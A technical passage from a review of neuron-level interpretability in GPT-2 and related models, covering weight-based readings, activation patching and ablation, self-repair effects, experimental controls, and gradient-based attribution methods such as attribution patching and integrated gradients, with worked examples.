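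In 2022, Geva and colleagues checked whether normalization affects their rankings by normalizing each value vector separately. The top 30 tokens before and after overlapped by 64.5% on average. This is reassuring about the lists, but normalizing a vector by itself can't show how that vector changes the scale of everything else in the residual stream.

### Reading the input side in the first layer

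A neuron's key vector is harder to interpret than its value vector, because the neuron's input depends on everything earlier in the model. Even in the first layer, attention gives a neuron information about the surrounding text, and the attention weights depend on that text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) presents a way to avoid this problem in GPT-2 small.

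To a good approximation, the weight that a first-layer head gives to position i is

weightᵢ = pᵢcᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ

For a given current token, pᵢ depends only on the position, and cᵢ depends mainly on the token there. The denominator is harder to handle because it depends on the whole text. But some heads spread their attention widely and don't distinguish much between tokens. Their denominators are averages over many tokens, so they vary fairly little from one text to another. Gibson selected six such heads, measured their denominators on a single "calibration text" and treated them as constants.

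With the denominators fixed, each token in the surrounding text adds separately to a neuron's input, and nearby tokens count for more. Gibson calculated the contribution of every vocabulary token to every first-layer neuron, with "the" as the current token, placed in the middle of GPT-2's 1,024-token window. More than 100 neurons were worth examining because at least 20 tokens made a large contribution to each, positive or negative.

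For neuron 704, the largest positive contributions come from tokens such as "British", "favour", "centre", "BBC" and "Manchester", and the largest negative ones from "favor", "color", "Texas", "baseball" and "gotten". The neuron fires on Commonwealth English, and not only on its spelling, since many of the tokens are places and institutions spelled the same everywhere. The neuron did not fire on the calibration text, so the finding can't be an accident of that text. Gibson also found neurons for astronomy, religion and code, and a second neuron for British English.

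Gibson then compared the estimates with the six heads' true contributions on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation across neurons was 0.95. The method does worse on texts with an unusual share of very common words such as "the". On the Bible, for example, it consistently underestimated the input to the religion neuron. It also estimates only part of a neuron's input, because the current token and the other six heads contribute too.

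Extending the method to deeper layers would be difficult because neurons there receive the output of earlier MLP layers as well as information about individual tokens. Many newer models also encode position by rotating vectors inside each attention head, so the weight no longer separates neatly into p and c.

### A map of the connections between components

Researchers can study deeper neurons by looking for earlier components whose outputs point in the direction that the neuron reads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, did this for every possible connection in GPT-2 small, including those between neurons and attention heads. If W is the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream, and R the matrix through which a later component reads from it, their *coupling coefficient* is

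C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two neurons, this is the absolute cosine of the angle between the value vector of the earlier one and the key vector of the later one. It is 1 if the vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles.

GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs in which one neuron could feed another. If the neurons' input and output vectors pointed in random directions, about 14 pairs would have a cosine above 0.2. Wang found 140,927, and calls the 2,066 with a cosine of at least 0.5 *wires*. On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The model therefore probably uses many of these connections, though two neurons can also correlate because they respond to the same input.

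Wang tested the neuron rankings on *induction heads*, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Inspector Maigret" and later reaches "Inspector" again, an induction head attends to "Maigret" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Wang identified five such heads by their behaviour and ranked the neurons in earlier layers by the sum of their squared coupling coefficients with these heads.

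Each test prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying the first. The *induction gain* is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, which for GPT-2 small is 12.61 − 0.21 = 12.40. Wang replaced the activations of the top-ranked neurons with their averages, and did the same for five random sets with as many neurons in each layer as the top-ranked set.

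| Neurons ablated | Share of all neurons | Induction gain lost | Loss of gain with random sets: median (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% (0.2%) |
| 300 | 0.8% | 3.4% | 0.1% (2.0%) |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 19.5% | 0.1% (0.9%) |

The ranking clearly identifies neurons that matter for induction, and it requires only the weights once the heads are known. But no small group of neurons is essential. Ablating the five heads removes 60.8% of the gain, three times as much as ablating 1,000 neurons. Induction is a hard test for a ranking of neurons because four of the five heads are each among the three heads in their layer that couple most weakly with neurons.

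The effect is also not entirely specific to induction, since ablating the top 1,000 neurons increased the loss on ordinary text by 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the random sets. In the smaller Pythia model that Wang tested, ablating the top 1,000 removed 37.1% of the gain but increased the loss on ordinary text by 1.42, so general damage may explain much of that result.

Wang describes the map as showing potential connections, not how much they are used. The coupling coefficient ignores vector length and activation, so a neuron can rank near the top even if its value vector is tiny or it almost never fires. A ranking that included both might find a smaller group of neurons with the same effect.

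### Named neurons in the last MLP layer

The last MLP layer should be the easiest to interpret, since only the final normalization comes between it and the output. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh tries to describe this whole layer in GPT-2 small, using the output weights and the activations on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh names 27 neurons and calls the other 3,040 or so "entangled".

Seven of the named neurons are "consensus" neurons, each of which fires on more than three quarters of tokens. The number firing at once predicts whether the layer helps. When none of them fires, the layer raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average, and when all seven fire, it lowers it by 0.020. The count may mostly track how hard the next token is to predict, and the layer has more room to help on hard tokens. Before the layer acts, the model's top candidate has an average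 probability of 0.057 when none fires and 0.249 when all seven do.

The other 20 neurons form what Balogh calls an exception handler. Five core neurons promote very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. One of these, neuron 2123, is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, often word fragments. Ten more mainly suppress wrong candidates, and the last five respond to boundaries such as paragraph breaks.

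Balogh writes all this as a short program in which neuron 2123 determines whether the exception handler runs, but calls the routing "diagnostic, not causal". Setting the neuron to zero changes *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss, by less than 0.1%. The neuron is a good indicator of which tokens count as exceptions, but removing it barely changes how the model processes them.

A neuron can have a large output and an easily readable list of tokens but little effect on perplexity. Ablating all 20 neurons raises perplexity by 2.1%. The core group accounts for 54% of the size of the layer's output on exception tokens, but ablating it raises perplexity by only 0.2%, probably because the rest of the model already gives common tokens higher probability. The ten suppressing neurons account for 23% of the output, and ablating them raises perplexity by 1.3%. Ablating the five boundary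 neurons lowers it very slightly.

Balogh also concludes, on weak evidence, that only the last layer has this kind of structure. In the last layer, the firing patterns of two core neurons overlap at 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an automatic search found nothing above 0.384 in earlier layers. But the same search found nothing above 0.123 in the last layer, so it missed the group Balogh had already identified there and could have missed similar groups in earlier layers.

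A final experiment compared weights alone with weights combined with activations. For 160 prompts about facts, Balogh added up the value vectors of the unnamed neurons, starting with those that contributed most, and ranked the vocabulary by the total. When the vectors were left unscaled, the correct answer never reached the top ten. When Balogh multiplied each vector by its neuron's activation, the correct answer reached the top ten for 18 prompts (11%). "Second" ranked first as the continuation of "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd as the capital of France. Balogh's explanation is that attention has already supplied most of these answers before the last MLP layer acts, and that the layer only strengthens or weakens them.

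## What activation patching and ablation sweeps show

To find out whether a model's output would be different without a neuron, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation while the model runs, because its activations and weights alone don't show this. Ablation is the crudest way to do this. *Activation patching* is more specific because it takes the new value from a run of the same model on a slightly different text.

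### The steps of a patching experiment

A 2023 hackathon project used activation patching to look for neurons that make GPT-2 large predict "an" rather than "a". The correct article depends on the word after it, which the model has not produced yet.

1. The researchers wrote two prompts that differ in one word. The clean prompt ends "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", and GPT-2 large gives "an" a probability of 64% as the next token. In the corrupted prompt the tree is a lemon tree, and the model predicts "a".
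2. They ran the model on the clean prompt and stored its activations.
3. They ran it on the corrupted prompt, but replaced one activation with the stored clean value. The rest of the network then computed its results from the altered value.
4. They measured how far the output had moved back towards the clean result.

For the last step they used the difference d between the score of "an" and the score of "a":

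share recovered = (d_patched − d_corrupted) / (d_clean − d_corrupted)

If the clean difference is 1, the corrupted difference is −2 and the patched difference is −0.5, the patch has recovered half of the gap. The recovered share can be negative or greater than 1.

The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. Both prompts are about picking fruit, so a neuron that makes the model expect an article will have nearly the same activation in both runs, and patching it will change almost nothing. This is useful for studying only "an" versus "a", but it can hide neurons that the behaviour depends on. For example, patching the first section's hypothetical "you" neuron between an abusive and a polite prompt would have no effect, although the toxic continuations depend on it.

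Researchers also patch activations between a model and a version of it that has had further training.

### What each direction tests

Copying a neuron's clean value into the corrupted run tests whether the neuron is *sufficient*, meaning that its clean value is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying its corrupted value into the clean run tests whether it is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour fails without the clean value. The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose two neurons, A and B, are both active in the clean run and inactive in the corrupted one.

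| How the behaviour depends on A and B | Clean value of A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted value of A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Behaviour returns | Nothing changes |
| Both are needed | Nothing changes | Behaviour disappears |

Running only one of these tests would miss A in one of the two cases. The neuron is also sufficient only together with all the processing that the two runs share, because the corrupted prompt keeps all but one word of the original.

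### Which value to put in the neuron's place

Ablation is meant to remove a neuron's entire contribution, not only the part that differs between two chosen prompts. Researchers usually replace the neuron's activation with zero, its average (*mean ablation*) or its value on an unrelated text (*resample ablation*). Any of these replacements can put the model into a state it never reaches on real text.

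Zero ablation is a mild change for a GPT-2 neuron that rarely fires, because its value is usually close to zero. But if a neuron is active on nearly every token, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they rarely received in training. Mean ablation keeps the neuron's average contribution, but the neuron may never take that average value. If a neuron is at 4 on half of all texts and at 0 on the rest, its average is 2, and a later neuron that reacts to anything above 1 will now react every time. One alternative is to set the neuron to its most common value.

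Resample ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a real one from another text, but this also brings in information from the wrong text. The result depends on which text the researcher picks, so one sample is not enough. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 replacement prompts for each ablation and still found large differences between their results. When a researcher resamples several neurons from different texts, each value is realistic, but the combination may not be.

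The final normalization, which divides the vector by its standard deviation s, adds a less obvious problem. If ablation makes that vector shorter, s falls to a smaller value s′, and everything else in the vector counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the resulting change in a token's score:

change in score = (s/s′ − 1) × original score + (s/s′) × change in direct contribution

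Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the ablated component directly contributed 0.2 of that, and s falls by about 2%, so s/s′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.2 and the second is −0.204. They nearly cancel, so the score barely changes and the component appears useless.

Rushing and Nanda measured this for one attention head in the last layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, on the 2% of tokens where the head helped most. Zero ablation reduced s on all of those tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been contributing to it. So resample ablation is probably the safest of the three for measuring importance, if the researcher can run enough samples.

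### Pronouns after professions

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was one of the first attempts to trace a GPT-2 behaviour to individual units in this way. It examines which pronoun the model predicts after a profession. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.

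Their method comes from medical statistics. A drug may cause headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which then affects their health too. *Mediation analysis* separates the part of the drug's effect that goes through the aspirin from the rest. In the language model, the change from "nurse" to "man" corresponds to the drug and a unit inside the network corresponds to the aspirin. There are three effects to measure:

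- The *total effect* is the proportional change in the odds when the text changes. Here it is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
- The *indirect effect* is the change when the text still contains "nurse" but the unit takes the value that it has for "man". This is activation patching, in the direction that tests sufficiency.
- The *direct effect* is the change when the text contains "man" but the unit keeps its value for "nurse". If this is much smaller than the total effect, the unit is necessary for most of the change.

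Later papers use the same terms differently. McGrath and colleagues use "direct effect" to mean a component's own contribution to the final scores, with all other components held fixed. Their "total effect" also includes everything that later layers do in response, so it corresponds to what Vig and colleagues call the "indirect effect."

Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They then replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". They tested the four standard GPT-2 models and a smaller distilled version that others had trained to imitate GPT-2. The average total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 225.2 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. Most of the effect came from stereotypically female professions, which averaged 129 in GPT-2 small, compared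 with 15 for male ones.

The effect was concentrated in a few units. In GPT-2 small, patching the top 4% of units at once had as large an effect as patching all of them. Of that 4%, 57% were in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, or the first layer after it.

The study shows that a small share of the coordinates carries most of the difference, but not that a few MLP neurons cause the bias. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream at the profession word, which are less likely than MLP neurons to have a meaning of their own. The concentration in early layers is also partly a result of the study's design. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with the embedding of "man" is the same as changing the word, so the embedding layer has to carry the full effect. After the last layer, the profession word's vector cannot influence the prediction, because no attention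 layer remains to move information from it to the end of the prompt.

Vig and colleagues also compared the effect of patching all units together with the sum of the effects of patching each one separately.

| Model | All units patched together | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled GPT-2 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 96.9 | 2.1 |
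| GPT-2 XL | 225.2 | 2.9 |

They conclude that the units reinforce each other. However, much of the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects could arise simply because odds multiply. If each of 100 units independently raises the odds by 5%, the separate effects add up to 5, but the joint effect is 1.05^100 − 1, or about 130. In a second experiment, on attention heads, the total effects were much smaller (0.25 in GPT-2 small), and the sum differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3% in any model. Log odds would be a better scale for measuring such effects, because independent contributions add up on that scale.

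### The "an" neuron in GPT-2 large

The search for "an" did lead to a single MLP neuron. The researchers first patched whole layers. Among the MLP layers, layer 0, which matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, and layer 31 of 35 (counting from 0) stood out. They then patched each of the 5,120 neurons in layer 31 separately, which is possible because neurons in the same layer do not take each other's output as input. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Patching the whole layer recovered 49%, so the other 5,119 neurons together added nothing.

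Two other kinds of evidence agree with this result. The neuron's value vector has a larger dot product with "an" than with any other token, and no other neuron in the model has as large a dot product with "an". On about 10 million tokens of varied text, the more strongly the neuron fired, the more likely the model was to predict "an", and at the highest activations "an" was always the top prediction. The neuron therefore promotes "an", and on at least one prompt it strongly affects the model's choice.

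The patching evidence is narrower than the rest because it comes from one pair of prompts and tests only sufficiency. Several other neurons also promote "an" fairly strongly, so the model might still predict the word on many prompts without neuron 892. The neuron is also not typical. When the researchers looked for a similar one for "though", the best candidate, neuron 1921 in layer 28, also promoted "however". GPT-2 large is also rather bad at predicting "an", which occurred 12,000 times in the 10 million tokens but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

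### Comparing years in GPT-2 small

One fixed value vector can produce "an", which is always the same token, but not the behaviour that Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should predict a number above 32. They measured the total probability of the two-digit years after the start year minus that of the rest, which averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

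For the corrupted prompts, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally promotes years after 1732 then promotes years after 1701, which include many wrong answers. They used a refinement, *path patching*, which changes what one component passes along one route and leaves its other connections unchanged. For example, a researcher can change what MLP layer 10 adds directly to the final scores while layer 11 still receives layer 10's original output.

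This led them to the last four MLP layers (8 to 11, counting from 0) and a handful of attention heads that carry the start year to the end of the sentence. When this group received the real start year and everything else received 01, the metric was still 72.7%, so the group is nearly sufficient. When the inputs were swapped, the metric fell to −36.6%. The negative value is expected, because GPT-2 assigns higher probability to years soon after the start year, and most years soon after 1701 come before the real start of the war.

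Next they patched each layer 10 neuron's direct contribution to the final scores. Most of the 3,072 neurons had almost no effect. No single neuron could compute "greater than", because a neuron's value vector is fixed and the right pattern changes with the start year, beginning at 33 for 1732 and at 61 for 1760. But neurons with different patterns can add up to the right one if their activations depend on the start year. The ten most important neurons together gave a rough version of the comparison, and the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper one.

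The sweep did not measure the effects that layer 10 neurons have through layer 11. This probably matters little, since patching layer 10's direct contribution cut performance by 56%, while patching its contribution through layer 11 cut it by only 16%. The same sweep would have been misleading for layer 8, where patching the direct contribution cut performance by 14% and patching the contribution through later layers cut it by 39%.

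### Neurons for the doer of an action

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked whether small sets of neurons carry information about who did what to whom. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", for example, the dog is the *agent*. They froze GPT-2, trained a simple output layer to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", and then set the neurons most associated with each role to zero, using at most 20 per layer. Changes in F1 are given in percentage points.

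| Model | Agent neurons set to zero | Time neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.8 | −3.9 |

Zeroing random neurons changed F1 by 0.4 points at most. Griffiths and Musolesi interpret the agent result as a sign that larger models spread this information over more units. Results from Pythia models partly support this, since the F1 loss shrank from 8.3 points at 70 million parameters to 1.5 at 160 million and vanished at 410 million. But in GPT-2, zeroing the time neurons had a clear effect only in the larger model. The method may have picked better agent neurons in one model and better time neurons in the other. The experiment also measured how well an added output layer could find answers, so it doesn't show that GPT-2's own next-word predictions depend on these neurons.

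### Why removing one neuron can mislead

A neuron that has almost no effect in a sweep may still matter, because another neuron may duplicate its role. If either of two neurons is enough for a behaviour, ablating only one will have no effect, but ablating both would destroy the behaviour.

Later layers can also make up for the loss even when no duplicate was active beforehand. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Ablating a layer usually lowered the score of the model's top answer by less than the layer had directly contributed, even though later layers also lost some of their input. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect.

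Late MLP layers compensated differently. They normally lower the top answer's score, and after an ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. An earlier explanation for such backup behaviour was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it learns to do without them. This model was trained without dropout, so its backup behaviour must have another cause.

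Those experiments removed whole layers of a model far larger than GPT-2. Rushing and Nanda found the same kind of compensation on ordinary text when they ablated single attention heads in several model families, including GPT-2. In one of their examples, a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the model compensates for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. The final normalization alone accounted for perhaps 30% of the compensation. Small groups of MLP neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt, accounted for some of the rest.

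A single MLP neuron usually contributes much less than a head, so later layers may react less when it is removed, but the results for heads and layers don't settle this. Those results do mean that a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a neuron is unimportant, though a large effect is stronger evidence that it matters.

Ablation results from GPT-2 may also differ from those of newer models for a reason unrelated to size. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output, even without ablation. The cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers averages about −0.2. The correction grows with the size of the first layer's output, so ablating something in that layer also removes part of the correction. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern,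 so a neuron's output may last longer in GPT-2's residual stream than in Llama's or Gemma's.

### Controls

Any large enough ablation damages a model, so the damage means little without a comparison. The most common control is to ablate random sets of the same size. For example, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, found 2,534 neurons in GPT-2 small (6.9% of the total) whose activations rose with how story-like a text was, and set them all to zero. On separate texts that people had rated, the increase in loss had a correlation of 0.84 with the story rating, compared with an average of −0.04 for ten random sets.

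This shows that the damage was specific to stories, though the correlation doesn't show how large the damage was. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their random sets were not distributed across layers in the same way as the targeted neurons. Removing neurons from an early layer can do more harm than removing as many from a late one, so a fairer control removes as many random neurons from each layer as the targeted set does, as the induction experiment in the previous section did. Ideally the random neurons would also have activations similar to those of the targeted neurons, since deleting neurons that rarely fire is a weak comparison.

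A second control is a task that shouldn't need the neurons. Liu and colleagues used elementary science questions for this in two larger models, Gemma and Llama, alongside questions about short narratives. Ablating the story neurons hurt performance on either set of questions no more than ablating random neurons did. So the neurons mattered for predicting story text, but there was no sign that the models needed them to answer questions about stories. GPT-2 small's answers were close to chance even before ablation, so control tasks this hard can't be used with it.

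The third control, fresh prompts, matters here for the same reason as in a search by activation. Even if no neuron in GPT-2 small affected a behaviour, the largest of the 36,864 estimated effects would typically be more than four standard deviations above zero.

New kinds of prompt can also show that a description is wrong. Hanna and colleagues found that their group of components worked almost as well for prices as for wars. It was also active on prompts that gave the year something ended and asked when it started, for which GPT-2 small wrongly predicted a later year. The components seem to promote larger numbers in certain contexts, whether or not a larger number is correct.

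Prompts that are too similar can make a unit look more general than it is. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the same task with a different unit of analysis, a large set of learned features that approximate GPT-2's MLP layers. The researchers chose features using a single prompt with the start year 1711. When they tried other start years, one feature affected the prediction only for years from about 1706 to 1714.

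### The cost of a full sweep

Each ablation needs its own run of the model. Testing every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts takes 36,864 × 100, or about 3.7 million runs. At 1,000 short prompts per second, that is about an hour. Storing the earlier layers' results and restarting from the ablated layer cuts the time roughly in half. GPT-2 XL has over eight times as many neurons, and each run requires about 12 times as much computation, so the same sweep takes about 100 times as much computation. Resample ablation with 15 replacement texts multiplies that by another 15.

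Sweeping over single neurons is therefore feasible in GPT-2, but not over combinations. GPT-2 small has about 679 million pairs of neurons. Testing each pair on 100 prompts would take 68 billion runs, or more than two years at the same speed, and the sweep would still miss any behaviour that three neurons can each produce on their own.

Most researchers save time by narrowing the search first. In the "an" experiment, patching the 36 MLP layers and then the 5,120 neurons of one layer took about 5,200 runs instead of 184,320. This approach can miss two important neurons in the same layer if they have opposite effects, because the effects cancel out when the researcher patches the whole layer. Gradient methods avoid that problem by estimating the effect of every neuron at once from a few runs.

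## Gradient estimates of each neuron's effect

Gradients can be used to estimate each neuron's effect without a full patching sweep. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the neuron's activation changes. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives this rate for every neuron at once. The estimate works well if the rate stays constant between the old activation and the new one, but it often doesn't.

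### Attribution patching

Let M be the number the researcher measures, such as the score of "an" minus the score of "a". Let a be a neuron's activation in the run that receives the patch, and a′ its activation in the other run. Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a) exactly. A Taylor series writes the same difference in terms of the derivatives of M at a:

M(a′) − M(a) = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a + ½ (a′ − a)² · ∂²M/∂a² + …

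Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed keeping only the first term:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

If a neuron's activation is 0.5 in one run and 2.5 in the other, and the gradient is 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the output is sensitive to that activation.

For each pair of prompts, the method runs two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. For 100 pairs in GPT-2 small, that equals 400 forward passes, compared with 3.7 million for an exact sweep. At 1,000 passes per second, the time falls from an hour to less than half a second.

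Researchers also use the method to find *circuits*, sets of components that together produce a behaviour. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) applied it to the connections between components and got better results than existing automated methods, which patched activations directly.

### A case where the estimate fails

Suppose a neuron affects M only through one GELU neuron in a later layer, whose activation adds directly to M. If the patch raises the later neuron's input from −3 to 2, M actually changes by GELU(2) − GELU(−3) = 1.954 + 0.004, or about 1.96. The gradient estimate multiplies the input change, 5, by the GELU's slope at −3, about −0.012. The result is about −0.06, which is far too small in magnitude and has the wrong sign.

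Patching in the opposite direction makes the gradient overestimate the size of the effect. The slope at 2 is 1.085, so the estimate is −5.43, while the true change is −1.96. Checking the top-ranked neurons with exact patches will catch an overrated neuron like this one, but it won't catch a neuron whose effect was underestimated so much that it never reached the top.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two classes of failure that make attribution patching miss important components. One occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises a token's score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is off by up to 10%, the estimated total could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19.

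### Integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients* fixes the GELU example by averaging the gradient over the whole path from a to a′:

M(a′) − M(a) = (a′ − a) · (average of ∂M/∂a between a and a′)

This is exact, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, researchers average over a handful of points. Five evenly spaced points are enough in the example:

| Input to the later neuron | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
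|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the GELU | −0.04 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.13 |

The average slope is 0.39, and 5 × 0.39 gives the right answer of 1.96.

Integrated gradients takes more compute than exact patching if the aim is to find the effect of patching each neuron separately. It has to vary each neuron's activation along a separate path while holding the others fixed. With five points per path, GPT-2 small needs 184,320 forward and backward passes per prompt, whereas exact patching needs only 36,864 forward passes.

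*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes EAP-IG, a variant that uses less compute by changing all the neurons together. It blends the token vectors of the two prompts in five steps and averages each neuron's gradient over those steps. The number of gradient passes doesn't depend on the number of neurons, but the scores no longer estimate the effect of patching one neuron alone. Suppose M is the product of two activations, A and B, which both go from 0 to 1. The gradient for A is the value of B, which averages ½ along the path, so each neuron gets a score of ½. This is a reasonable way to split the credit, but it doesn't match the result of either patching experiment. Patching A alone into the first run changes nothing, while removing A alone from the second run lowers M by 1.

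### Second-order corrections

Another option is to keep the second term of the Taylor series, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use it both to correct the estimate and to warn when the estimate is unreliable. With δ = a′ − a and H = ∂²M/∂a²:

corrected estimate = δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δ²H

reliability score = |½ δ²H| / |δ · ∂M/∂a|

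For an attention head, whose output is a vector, H is a matrix and δ²H becomes δᵀHδ. A score near 0 means a straight line fits well, and a score near 1 means the first omitted term is as large as the estimate.

In the GELU example, the second derivative at −3 is −0.031, so the correction is ½ × 25 × −0.031, or −0.39. The corrected estimate is −0.45, which is even further from the actual change of 1.96, but the reliability score of 6.5 clearly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang handle large changes by splitting the path into several steps and computing a new gradient and second derivative at each one. With five steps, the estimate is 1.97.

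They recommend scoring every component and correcting only those with high scores. However, the score already contains the correction. Selecting components this way saves work only if the selected ones then get a method that takes more compute, such as a correction in several steps or an exact patch.

The score is also a fairly rough filter. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all heads and neurons. These included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

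The correction's effect depends heavily on the kind of component. These are median errors relative to exact patching:

| Model | Component | Attribution patching | With one-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Attention heads | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 small | MLP neurons, before the nonlinearity | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| Pythia, 410 million | MLP neurons, before the nonlinearity | 35.2% | 11.7% |
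| Pythia, 410 million | MLP neurons, after the nonlinearity | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | MLP neurons, before the nonlinearity | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | MLP neurons, after the nonlinearity | 6.2% | 6.1% |

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component, rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. For attention heads this is almost true by definition, because the patch is applied to the head's output, after any nonlinearity in the head itself.

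For MLP neurons the conclusion is doubtful. Their evidence is that the second derivative of M is 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two barely correlate (r = 0.04). But by the chain rule, if z is the neuron's input and m = σ(z) its activation,

∂²M/∂z² = σ″(z) · ∂M/∂m + σ′(z)² · ∂²M/∂m²

The first term is the part due to the neuron's own nonlinearity. It includes ∂M/∂m, which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. So σ″(z) could correlate poorly with the total even if the first term made up nearly all of it.

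In the same table, however, patching after the nonlinearity instead of before it cuts the error in the smaller Pythia model from about 35% to 4%, although the downstream network is the same in both cases. Most of the error for neurons therefore probably comes from their own nonlinearity, and a researcher can avoid it by patching after the nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang consider plain attribution patching good enough at that point. They don't report errors after the nonlinearity for GPT-2, but its errors before the nonlinearity are close to Pythia's, so its errors after it may well be too.

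Medians can hide large errors for the components that matter most. Zhang and Wang also looked at the five attention heads in GPT-2 small with the largest true effects, and expressed their average error as a share of the range of true effects. They used two tasks. In *indirect object identification*, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other task was the comparison of years that Hanna and colleagues studied.

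| Method | Indirect object | Comparing years |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 18.1% | 44.1% |
| One-step correction | 12.0% | 33.8% |
| Five-step correction | 3.0% | 23.3% |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 3.3% | 33.0% |

On the first task, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one head in layer 4 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th.

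Integrated gradients had an error of 33%, which is strange because the method should converge on the exact answer. Either ten points were too few, or the exact and estimated effects were measured slightly differently. In Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, integrated gradients and the five-step correction both still had errors of about 41% on prompts about facts, which raises the same question.

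The correction is fast only when one calculation covers many components. In GPT-2 small, it took 1.1 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.4 seconds for plain attribution patching. But this shared calculation multiplies H by the changes in all the components together, so each component's correction also includes its interactions with the others. Computing the correction separately for each neuron avoids this, but takes longer than an exact patch.

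*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a few well-chosen components exactly, which is computationally feasible, and uses the errors it finds to adjust attribution patching's estimates for the rest. This approach is motivated by a toy example on GPT-2, in which a few components accounted for most of the error and each component's error was similar across prompts within a task.

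### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a different multiplier. It comes from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, an older technique that starts from a network's output and divides the credit for it among the components of each earlier layer in turn. In GPT-2 this amounts to an ordinary backward pass with two changes:

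- The GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant, so the slope is Φ(x) instead of the true derivative.
- RelP also treats as a constant the standard deviation s that layer normalization divides by.

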